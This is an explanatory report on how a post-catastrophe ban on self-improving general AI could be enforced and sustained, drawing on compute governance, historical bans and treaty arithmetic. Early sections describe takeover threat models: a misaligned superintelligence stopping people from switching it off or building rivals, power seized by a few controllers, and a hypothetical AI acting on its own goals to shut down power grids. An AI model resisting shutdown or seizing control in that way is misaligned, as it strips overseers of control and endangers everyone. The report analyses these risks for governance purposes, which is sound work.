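# Banning self-improving general AI after a catastrophe: how a prohibition could be enforced and sustained for centuries

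## The problem and its background

A ban on self-improving general AI would be a law, or a treaty backed by national laws, that forbids anyone to build a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, especially one that can design its own successors. Several groups now propose bans of this kind as a precaution. This report examines how a society that has already suffered a disaster caused by AI could enforce such a ban and sustain it for generations, perhaps for centuries. No society has been in this position, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of historical bans on other things, draft treaties that no state has signed, technical studies of chips and software, and calculations, and these are not all equally reliable.

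### What it takes to make an AI model

Current AI models are neural networks. A neural network consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through the network, and an automatic procedure, rather than an engineer, gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Running the finished model, for example to answer questions or write software, is called inference.

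The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Close the Gates* (Aguirre 2024), an essay against building superhuman AI, cites an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. One Nvidia H100, an AI chip, performs at best around 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would need more than six hundred years to do that training run alone. Developers therefore link thousands of chips together. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. People who write about AI policy often count computing power in "H100-equivalents", even when other chips supply it.

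Chips like these are expensive, specialised and needed in large numbers. A large training run is hard to conceal because someone has to buy the chips, house them and supply them with power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases most of its scheme for enforcing a ban on these facts. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, and includes a full draft treaty.

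A training run produces the model's weights, which are stored as a file. Anyone who obtains a copy through purchase, leak or theft can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train, and can copy the file again. Training also takes less computation over time, because researchers keep finding better methods (algorithmic progress). Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year.

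### Why self-improvement changes the stakes

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing Go, reading X-rays or steering a car. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform at about human level across all kinds of cognitive work, and superintelligence would be substantially better than people at all of it. In practice the boundaries blur, because today's general-purpose models already beat most people at some tasks and fail at others that a child can do.

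AGI could lead to superintelligence because AI research is itself cognitive work, which a system at human level in every field could do. Its owner could run many copies at once, day and night, to find better training methods. Those methods would yield a more capable model from the same chips, and that model would be a better researcher. Scher and colleagues think this loop, called recursive self-improvement, might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. This is a forecast, since nobody has observed the loop run from AGI to superintelligence. It may turn out slower, for instance if new ideas need large experiments and chips are scarce, but the people who design a ban can hardly count on that.

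A breach of most prohibitions does limited harm, and the authorities can respond. A breach that produced superintelligence might leave them no chance to respond, for either of two reasons. First, the system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its makers intended. A misaligned system much more capable than people could prevent them from switching it off or building a rival, and Scher and colleagues think that human extinction would be a plausible result, whether deliberate or a side effect. Second, the system might obey its makers, who could then gain economic, military and technological power that nobody else could match. Scher and colleagues guess that control might rest with between one and ten people. With that power, the violators could abolish the ban and whatever body had enforced it.

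Both arguments assume that the violator gets far ahead before anyone reacts. If the self-improvement loop took ten years and inspectors noticed it in the second year, the violation would be a grave crisis, but the ban might survive. So one successful violation may be irreversible, and how likely that is depends on how fast the loop runs, which nobody knows.

This uncertainty explains why proposals chiefly about superintelligence stop AI development at an earlier point. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research. Once such a system exists, they argue, controls on training are no longer enough, so the authorities must also police inference, because running the model produces the next advance and better algorithms can make up for restricted hardware. A society that acts after a disaster may already have such a system, since the model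 that did the damage, or one like it, may still be stored on someone's disks.

### The idea of a ban, from *Erewhon* to a draft treaty

The idea is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving much as living things do and might one day supplant people. He developed this idea in part of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel whose narrator finds a country that has given up advanced machinery. Four or five hundred years earlier, a scholar there had written a book arguing that machines would displace mankind, and it persuaded the country. A civil war followed and is said to have halved the population. The victors wrecked the more complicated machines, burned the treatises on mechanics, and outlawed any further invention. They kept only machinery that had been in use for more than 271 years, a cutoff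 they reached through a series of compromises.

The scholar's argument resembles the modern one, despite the comedy around it. He says he fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine. He wants people to destroy the most advanced ones while they still can, because he thinks machines will turn from servants into masters by steps too small to notice. He also thinks people would die out in six weeks without any tools, so he asks them to give up only as many machines as they can spare. Every serious proposal since has had to make a similar exception, today usually for narrow AI. The mathematician Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* around 1951, when he wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

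The idea is best known as the Butlerian Jihad, a name from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965). The story takes place some ten thousand years after the Jihad, a crusade against computers, thinking machines and conscious robots that lasted 93 years by the dates in the book's glossary. Its chief commandment survives in the scripture of Herbert's future: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Specially trained people called mentats do the work that computers once did, and manufacturers on the planet Ix sell devices that barely comply with the rule or slightly break it.

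Gwern's *Dune notes* collects passages from Herbert's own novels and argues that the Jihad was a revolt against dependence on machines. In those passages, people had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, which let other men who owned machines enslave them. The quoted passages seem to support this reading, though readers often take the Jihad for a war of survival against murderous robots, and a series of prequels that Herbert's son began publishing with a co-author in 2002 tells it that way. Gwern is also puzzled that the most calculating factions in the novels still keep the rule after thousands of years, even though it hinders their own plans, and can find no reason for it beyond a taboo left over from the Jihad. The novels are fiction, so they are not evidence that a ban could last that long.

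Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the argument from fiction into nonfiction with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for the magazine *Wired*. He proposed "relinquishment" of the most dangerous possibilities in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which people would achieve by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He was worried that the products of these technologies could copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but small groups could unleash the new dangers with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. He was encouraged that the United States had unilaterally given up biological weapons, reasoning that others could easily duplicate such weapons once someone had made the effort of creating them. He thought verification would be difficult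 but possible, and harder the more the forbidden work resembled legitimate work.

Joy wrote his essay partly in reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had prompted Joy's worries. Kurzweil answered within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), arguing that the developments Joy feared were inevitable and should be managed through ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Later proposals for a ban have met the same objection that the technology is inevitable.

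Joy has so far been wrong about what AI requires, because the most capable models have needed very large facilities and scarce chips. This is the main reason anyone thinks a ban could be enforced. But he was right that knowledge needs no mining or refining and that people can copy it freely. If algorithmic progress continues long enough, the world will look more like the one he described.

For two decades relinquishment remained a minority view. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence in which the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The institute lists among the signatories the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon from the American right, and Susan Rice, who served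 in Democratic administrations. The sentence that such different people signed leaves nearly everything open, including who would enforce the prohibition and how.

The MIRI draft followed in November 2025 and is an attempt to supply those details. Scher and colleagues describe a coalition led by the United States and China that finds existing AI chips, tracks new ones, prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and restricts research that leads towards superintelligence, while leaving existing AI applications in use. They concede that the political will for this did not exist when they wrote. The draft is meant to prevent a catastrophe, so it does not cover governing after one, but a society in that position would need largely the same measures.

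### Permanent, indefinite and timed bans

People use "ban", "pause" and "moratorium" for the same proposals, and the looseness hides a real difference. The October 2025 statement is a good example. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put it under the heading of a "moratorium". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a ban until the technology is safe to deploy. Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took it to mean that nobody should be allowed to bring superintelligence about under anything like present conditions. The three kinds of prohibition differ in what ends them:

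- A permanent ban has no provision for ending. The commandment in *Dune* is of this kind, and so, as far as the novel tells, is the law in *Erewhon*.
- An indefinite ban with end conditions stays in force until certain things are true, however long that takes.
- A timed moratorium lapses on a set date unless governments renew it.

Most current proposals are indefinite bans that would end if certain conditions were met. The October statement would lift its ban only if scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. Scher and colleagues suggest a longer list of conditions, which includes a field of alignment research with years of successes, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring.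 They think a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk a good deal compared with the present race but might also be too short, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. Aguirre leans towards permanence, asking for an "indefinite hard limit" on the computation that goes into a single model and adding "perhaps not ever", but he also allows that humanity could deliberately choose to proceed later.

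A moratorium expires by default, so its supporters must win every renewal. An indefinite ban stays in force until its opponents show that the conditions for lifting it have been met, which gives them a lasting incentive to claim that they have. If those conditions remain unmet for long enough, the ban comes to resemble a permanent one in all but wording. Whether it should ever formally become permanent is a separate dispute.

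### Three difficulties

A violation may be small and hidden, but inspectors currently have the advantage because a violator needs thousands of chips and people with rare skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research. The inspectors' advantage shrinks if research continues. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today and that the number required keeps falling by two-thirds each year, even without better chips. After nine years, one chip would be enough. That rate is an average from a period of open and heavily funded research, so it would presumably drop under a ban that restricted such work, but it would have to drop close to zero for a limit on chips to remain effective for a century.

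The reward for a violation may also be very large, and it grows as compliance improves, because a lone violator has no competitor who could catch up. Fear can motivate violations as well as greed. A government that suspects a rival of running a secret project may conclude that it would be safer to build the AI first. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to face this choice between the risk that somebody else is cheating and the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Penalties that deter ordinary crimes may do little to deter a violator who would gain the power to cancel them by succeeding.

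A ban would also have to last after the fear that produced it has faded. Immediately after a disaster, the public will need little persuading and will probably accept inspections, expense and lost conveniences that it would have refused the year before. Its grandchildren will know the disaster from school. They will still bear the burdens of the ban, and they may have sick relatives whom a forbidden system might have cured. If technical progress has made violations easier in the meantime, they will need stricter enforcement than the survivors did, but they will be less afraid and so less willing to accept it. Butler imagined this fading as harmless. Three centuries after the war in *Erewhon*, passions had cooled and only a lunatic would have thought of bringing the machines back. By then, however, scholars had begun to collect the surviving fragments, purely out of historical interest, and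 had worked out what each machine was for.

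## What past bans show about how long a ban can last

Any estimate of how long an AGI ban would last has to come from bans on other things, and it depends largely on which comparison is chosen. Someone who starts from drug approvals and building codes will think that states can hold back almost anything, while someone who starts from the spread of the steam engine will think that they can't hold back anything of value.

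### Choosing the cases

*Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws an optimistic comparison with existing regulation. It points out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, and that the United States regulates medical devices, pest control and dozens of other industries, which it argues is often done far too strictly. These examples show that governments can slow a technology down, but they are weak evidence that governments could keep one out of the world for centuries. Ordinary regulators can tolerate some violations because the violators don't gain the power to abolish the regulator, as a self-improving AI might.

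The research group AI Impacts selects cases more strictly. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because using it would have harmed others. This rule excludes inventions that merely failed to sell. A case is more comparable to AGI if violators could also have worked in secret and rival states all had to hold back together. Very few historical cases meet all of these conditions.

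Historical cases that poorly match an AGI ban can still be useful. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that the comparison can serve as a source of concepts, a warning against approaches that failed, and a reminder that governments once took radical proposals seriously, even where the two technologies differ a good deal. But it can't be used in these ways to estimate a ban's odds of survival, which requires cases that resemble an AGI ban in the respects that make bans fail.

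### Maas's survey of restraint

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, compiled the largest collection of candidate cases, with about 160 examples of technological delay, restraint or abandonment, but said that many of them needed much more analysis. He drew on them in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog.

Past cases of technological restraint vary widely. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon, although an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, but it was never built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

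Maas argues that people undercount the cases in which states held back from a technology, because weapons that nobody built are much less well known than those that exist. When historians notice a technology that a state gave up, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Some of the decisions had other causes, including bureaucratic infighting, treaty commitments and worry about the risks. He concludes that people should be somewhat less pessimistic about restraint, though he does not claim that restraint on AI would be easy or wise.

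The argument is sound, but it concerns how often people refrain from building a technology, and a long ban depends on how long they keep refraining. The list may also overcount. Maas accepts that in some cases the people in charge simply thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and a ban on something nobody wants doesn't show whether bans can hold. One of his examples of delay is the neural network, which early funding and hardware for a rival approach may have held back by decades, but today's AI industry is built on neural networks.

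He also lists features that helped past restraint and that AI seems to lack or have only weakly. Many abandoned projects needed long development, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. Often a single institution controlled the whole line of work and could stop it. Sometimes the public found the technology repellent. A disaster would probably turn the public against AI, but it would not remove the profits from intermediate products, especially if the law still allowed narrow AI.

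### Three temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts studied fewer cases in more depth. Its report *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on Jeffrey Heninger's studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

Geoengineering here means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that. Disapproval among climate scientists and campaigning by small advocacy groups prevented even modest experiments, without a treaty. AI Impacts' table *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates this restraint from 1974. But the taboo on discussing geoengineering in research broke in 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal defied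 it, and within two years the number of papers grew more than twentyfold. A small, close community can keep a norm strong for decades, but the norm may still depend on a few prestigious people.

Ethics committees held back challenge trials. Earlier COVID-19 vaccines might have saved many thousands of lives, yet nobody ran a challenge trial until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts thinks part of the reason is that a committee gets blamed for approving something harmful but gets little credit for approving something useful. An authority with the same incentives would be slow to license anything that resembled AGI.

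AI Impacts has a serious doubt about its own cases because nobody knows who would have captured the value. Pfizer would not obviously have earned more by finishing a month sooner, whereas the maker of an AGI would expect to keep a large part of the gains. AI Impacts adds that even a regime as successful as nuclear regulation might not be good enough for AI, since a single system could endanger everybody.

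These cases are also recent. In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, Heninger says that most of the historical evidence comes from global pauses lasting about 50 years, which is useful for thinking about a century but much less useful for a millennium. Evidence about centuries has to come from older cases, and people usually look to Japan.

### The Japanese gun ban that was not one

Maas's list includes a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed Japan from 1603 to 1867. English-speaking readers know the story mainly from Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), according to which the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and the country became almost free of them. If that were true, it would be the best precedent available, because a whole country would have given up a useful and well-understood technology for two centuries.

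Japanese historians reject the story that Japan gave up guns, as Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?*. In 1588, before the Tokugawa period, the warlord Hideyoshi Toyotomi ordered villagers to hand over swords, bows, spears and firearms. But the next article of the order mentioned only swords, and officials mostly used the order to stop villagers from carrying them, since a pair of swords marked a man as a warrior. Villagers kept their guns to protect crops and to hunt. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. After a great uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back the next year.

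The authorities did suppress the use of guns in private fights. Under an ordinance of 1610, the penalty for taking up bows, spears or firearms in a quarrel over land or water was death for everyone in the village. Lords and villagers also seem to have tacitly agreed not to shoot at each other during protests. Villages managed the guns day to day, and one village refused to let a man keep his gun because his neighbours judged him selfish. Enomoto finds that this control worked fairly well until the nineteenth century, when landless outlaws began to acquire guns illegally.

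Japan's experience with guns is decent evidence that people can limit the use of a weapon for two centuries under unusual conditions. The country was at peace and had little to fear from abroad, and a gunshot in a village is hard to hide. This history is not evidence that a society can abolish a technology and forget it.

Enomoto also describes a more relevant ban, Japan's strict modern gun law. It began in 1945, when the Allied occupation insisted on disarming the population despite the Japanese government's initial resistance. By the end of March 1946 the authorities had collected nearly 396,000 rifles and 898,000 swords. An ordinance that year banned civilian guns in principle, with licences for hunting, and Japan kept the general prohibition after it regained independence in 1952. A rule that foreigners imposed after a catastrophe has become ordinary law and lasted 80 years, although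 it did not stop a man from killing the former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a homemade gun in 2022.

### Britain's failure to keep its machines at home

Britain's bans on exporting industrial skills and machinery were closer to an AGI ban in one respect, because what they restricted was very valuable. According to a history published by Grove Atlantic, a 1719 law forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France or any other rival country. Parliament later outlawed the export of tools and textile machinery. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Agents of Industrialization*, artisans could not legally leave until 1825, and the ban on exporting textile machinery lasted until 1843.

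Neither law worked. According to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), people frequently smuggled workers, machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s to the 1840s, until the government came to see its policy as futile and repealed it. For *Damming the Flood* (1977), Jeremy studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the effort. He found that the policy grew more contradictory and less enforceable over time, despite the officials' great ingenuity.

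Erdil and Besiroglu think these machines are among the closest analogues to AI, because very few technologies have seemed able to multiply a society's output. They judge it unlikely that regulation would hold back AI-driven growth for several decades. But they allow that large, visible failures might scare people into action, and a society that had just been through a disaster would be in that situation.

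Britain's failure is an imperfect guide to AI for other reasons too. The ban protected British profits, so no other country had a motive to help enforce it. The British state was also weak. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's notes on Jeremy's article, describes smugglers loading heavy machinery at major ports, and contrasts this with the foreign firms that now carefully obey American export rules for fear of penalties. Still, the emigration law failed even though it stood for 106 years, longer than any modern arms treaty has lasted, so a ban's repeal date reveals little about how long the ban was effective.

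### Nine bans side by side

The table's entries for value and visibility are rough judgements. AI Impacts has estimated the monetary value of geoengineering, but it lists chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the coolants and propellants that damage the ozone layer) and weapons only as plausible cases it has not investigated.

| Ban | Duration | Enforcer | Value of the forbidden thing | Visibility of violations | Outcome |
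|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of guns in Tokugawa Japan | About 250 years | Shogunate, lords, villages | Low for fighting in peacetime | High | Villagers kept guns and rarely shot at people |
| Civilian guns in modern Japan | Since 1946 | Occupation forces, then police | Modest | Medium | Few guns apart from licensed ones |
| Emigration of British artisans and export of machinery | 1719–1825 for artisans; until 1843 for machinery | One state with weak customs | Very high | Low | Constant smuggling, then repeal |
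| Biological weapons | Treaty in force since 1975 | Member states, with no inspectorate | Uncertain | Very low | The Soviet Union signed and kept a secret programme |
| Chemical weapons | Treaty in force since 1997 | International inspectorate | Modest for well-armed states | High for attacks, low for small stocks | Members destroyed their declared stocks; Syria used sarin after joining |
| Nuclear weapons, for most states | Treaty in force since 1970 | International inspectors and the great powers | Very high | High for tests, medium for plants | Most states abstain; four outside the treaty have the bomb |
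| Cloning a human baby | National laws since the 1990s | National authorities | Low | Low | No confirmed case |
| CFCs | Treaty in force since 1989 | Governments, with trade restrictions | High, then low once substitutes existed | High | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Geoengineering | Since about 1974 | Scientists and campaigners | $1–10 trillion a year, shared by everyone | High at large scale | No large-scale use |

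The bans that came closest to full success covered things that few people wanted badly or that could be replaced. CFCs are the clearest example. Chemical companies found substitutes, so a country that complied gave up little, and scientists could measure the gases in the air. When emissions of one banned CFC rose again in the 2010s, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. AGI has no obvious substitute for someone who wants its full power.

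Among past targets of control, nuclear weapons are closest to AGI in value, and the record of restricting them is mixed. Heninger notes that far fewer countries have them than could build them, and that nobody has tested a larger bomb than the one the Soviet Union set off in 1961. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI controls to work more like nuclear arms control than like the regulation of nuclear energy, with states coordinating to some extent but some developing the technology anyway. One study in Hatz's review contrasts the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way of locking in American dominance and rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. It also let them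 keep their own weapons, an exemption that an AGI ban could not safely copy.

### Use, possession and development

A ban can forbid people to use a thing, to possess it or to develop it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further for biological weapons and forbade states to develop, produce or stockpile them.

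Bans on use are the easiest to enforce. Victims notice violations, and they or their allies can retaliate, which gives both sides a reason to hold back. The Tokugawa rules on guns were bans of this type. Bans on possession or development are harder to enforce because possession can be hidden and development can look like legitimate work, such as vaccine research.

An AGI ban has to prohibit development, since the first success may be irreversible. After a disaster, it would also have to prohibit possession of any surviving models. The closest precedent in form is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated on a large scale while it was a party to the treaty.

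Past bans are a weaker precedent for an AI ban than their length suggests. The world survived the Soviet biological weapons programme, so people can reasonably say that the biological treaty has lasted half a century. With superintelligence, one successful violation might end the ban for good. By that standard, the biological treaty would have failed almost at once, the chemical treaty would have failed in Syria, and the nuclear treaty would have failed with North Korea, which left it in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The cloning ban would still stand, but hardly anyone has tried very hard to break it.

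Heninger argues in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that governments can prevent innovation much more easily than proliferation. Innovation needs rare clusters of talent and money, which seldom re-form elsewhere after regulation breaks them up. Once a technology exists, others can copy the designs and see that it is worthwhile. A society that banned AGI before anyone had built it would have this advantage, but much of it would be lost if an AGI had already caused the disaster.

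### The arithmetic of survival

We cannot reliably estimate an AGI ban's failure rate from past bans, but we can calculate how low that rate would have to be for the ban to have a given chance of lasting for centuries. Let *p* be the annual failure risk, the chance that a ban still in force at the start of a year breaks down during that year. If *p* never changes, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

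| Annual failure risk | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.035% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

A ban with a 1% risk of failing each year has about a one in twenty chance of lasting 300 years. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the risk has to be about 0.035% a year, or one failure in roughly 2,850 years.

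The same problem appears if one counts attempts instead of years. Suppose there is one serious attempt to build AGI each decade, and the authorities have an independent 95% chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all 30 attempts in 300 years is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. For a 90% chance, they would have to stop about 99.65% of attempts, or all but one in 285. Deterrence would also improve the odds. If it halved the number of attempts to 15, the chance of stopping them all would rise to 46%. Halving the share of attempts that get through, from 5% to 2.5%, would help almost exactly as much.

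The four real treaties in the table (on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and on CFCs) have a combined age of about 175 years. All four are still in force, but that doesn't show that a ban would last for centuries. If each had a constant 1.7% risk of collapse a year, there would still be a 5% chance that all four would have survived this long, and a ban with that risk has less than a 1% chance of reaching 300 years. The table also omits treaties that have ended, such as the one limiting missile defences (1972 to 2002) and the one abolishing American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles (1988 to 2019). Adding those two gives two collapses in about 235 treaty-years, a little under 1% a year. The sample is tiny and hand-picked, so this is not an estimate for AGI, but it suggests that assuming a 1% annual risk is not especially pessimistic, even when only the end of the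 treaty counts as failure and secret violations do not.

To last 300 years, a ban must have an annual risk of collapse no higher than 0.035%, and no plausible amount of history could confirm a rate that low. Being 95% sure of it from experience alone would require observing about 8,500 treaty-years without a collapse.

### Why the risk would change with age

The formula is based on the assumption that a ban in its 200th year is as fragile as a new one. This simplifies the calculation, but nobody has shown that it is true of bans in general.

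A ban's risk of collapse might fall over time as inspectors gain experience, courts settle the doubtful cases, and the people who know how to build the forbidden thing retire and die. Old bans can also look safer because the weak ones have gone. If half of a large group of bans had a constant 5% risk of collapse each year and the other half had a constant 0.1% risk, the average risk would start at about 2.6%. After 50 years most of the weak bans would have collapsed, and the average among the survivors would be about 0.5%, although no individual ban had become stronger.

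The risk that a ban fails might instead rise as fear fades and budgets shrink. For AI, better algorithms and cheaper chips would add to that risk unless the ban also held them back. Technical progress also weakens bans on poison gas and cloning, but perhaps not as much.

Whether a ban's annual risk of ending rises or falls over time can matter more than where that risk starts. Suppose one ban's risk starts at 1% and halves every 50 years, while another's starts at 0.1% and doubles every 50 years. After a century, the second ban is more likely to still be in force, at 81% against 58%. After three centuries, its chance has fallen to about 1%, while the first ban's is 49%.

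## Acting in the first years after the disaster

What governments do in the first few months of a ban partly determines how risky it will be in its second century. If copies of a dangerous model spread in that time, or owners hide their chips, later governments may be unable to undo the damage. The public will also accept stricter controls in those months than at any later time. But officials will have to act before they know what happened, and possibly while the system that caused the disaster is still running.

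### How far disasters change policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that draws attention to a public problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some change political agendas and eventually policy.

On average, disasters seem to have only a weak effect on policy. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, followed 85 countries over eight years. Countries with more or worse disasters generally did not improve their policies for reducing disaster risk more than others did, even after the researchers allowed for income, the type of hazard and the policies each country began with. Floods and earthquakes are familiar, so the result may not apply to a catastrophe without precedent, but it is a reason to doubt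 that a higher death toll by itself produces better law.

A disaster can also lead to sweeping changes that don't address what went wrong. Birkland's 2009 article *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Emergency crews in New York and at the Pentagon performed fairly well that day, and the failures were elsewhere, for instance in intelligence. Yet Congress moved the federal emergency agency, FEMA, into a new Department of Homeland Security. The FBI and the CIA had far more power to prevent an attack but stayed out of the department, while FEMA was politically weaker and could not resist the move. FEMA's attention shifted to terrorism, which Birkland argues damaged the country's ability to handle natural disasters. He adds that FEMA's decline had begun earlier and that Hurricane Katrina might have overwhelmed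 any agency. After an AI disaster, legislators could make the same mistake by reorganising a weak civilian regulator while leaving military AI programmes alone.

### The ten months after Hiroshima

The closest precedent for a worldwide prohibition proposed straight after a shock is the American attempt to put atomic energy under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains why people took such a radical idea seriously. Many expected the next war to wipe out cities. The Second World War had discredited ordinary politics, and governments were already founding new international bodies. Atomic scientists, then at the height of their prestige, campaigned for international control.

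In March 1946 a committee advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The committee thought inspections alone would not work, so it wanted the Authority to own the world's uranium and run every activity with a military use. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. The plan also relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel to make it usable in reactors but not in bombs, which turned out to be impossible.

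President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch changed the plan to return mining and refining to private companies. He also let no state veto punishments, which might include atomic attack, and asked for a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The United States would meanwhile keep its bombs. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union could bargain only with American ignorance of its scientific progress and its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

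The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would set its own penalties, and the veto would remain. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Americans wanted agreement on controls before they reduced their arsenal, the Soviets wanted the bomb banned first, and neither side gave way in six months of debate. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to nothing, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The US Department of Energy's official history page, *international control*, describes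 the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

Fairer stages would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Many American officials expected their lead to last for years, so they did not fear an arms race enough to give much up. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts from Soviet cables that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The same cables show that in November 1946 he approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, about a month after a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. A government's public support for inspections after an AI disaster would therefore be poor evidence that it had stopped its own work.

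The timing was also bad. Baruch presented the formal proposal in June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. News of Soviet spies had hardened American opinion that February, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control by the middle of the year. A society hit by an AI disaster could start from Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, whereas no one had a draft treaty for atomic weapons in August 1945.

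An attempt to control AI after a disaster might have another advantage over early efforts to control nuclear weapons. The United States had used the bomb to win a war and had not suffered from it, whereas the country that leads in AI could be the main victim of an AI disaster. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out a disadvantage, which is that states owned nuclear technology in its early decades, while private companies are developing most AI.

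### What the public supports

Poll results from those months varied with the question asked. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, but 90% thought their country could not keep it for long. In October only 17% favoured control through the UN Security Council, while 67% wanted the great powers and other countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. Zaidi and Dafoe collect these figures, which suggest that people were more willing to ban the weapon than to accept the institution that would have enforced the ban.

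Support for an AI ban could split in the same way. The signatures on the October 2025 statement don't help predict whether it would, because people chose whether to sign and the statement doesn't specify how a ban would be enforced. A poll taken after a disaster would be useful to a government only if people were asked about inspectors, searches of data centres and limits on research as well as the ban itself.

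### When nobody agrees on the cause

Suppose an AI system has shut down the power grids of several countries and many people have died. Terrorists may have instructed it to, engineers may have made an error, or the system may have acted on goals of its own. People who blame terrorists will want tighter control over who can use powerful models, while those who blame the engineers will want licences and safety standards. Only the belief that the system acted on its own leads directly to a ban on building such systems, and each company and government will have reasons to prefer one of the other explanations. Even without bad faith, people interpret the same evidence about AI risk differently, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes in a list of open questions about "warning shots", disasters large enough to cause alarm but small enough to recover from.

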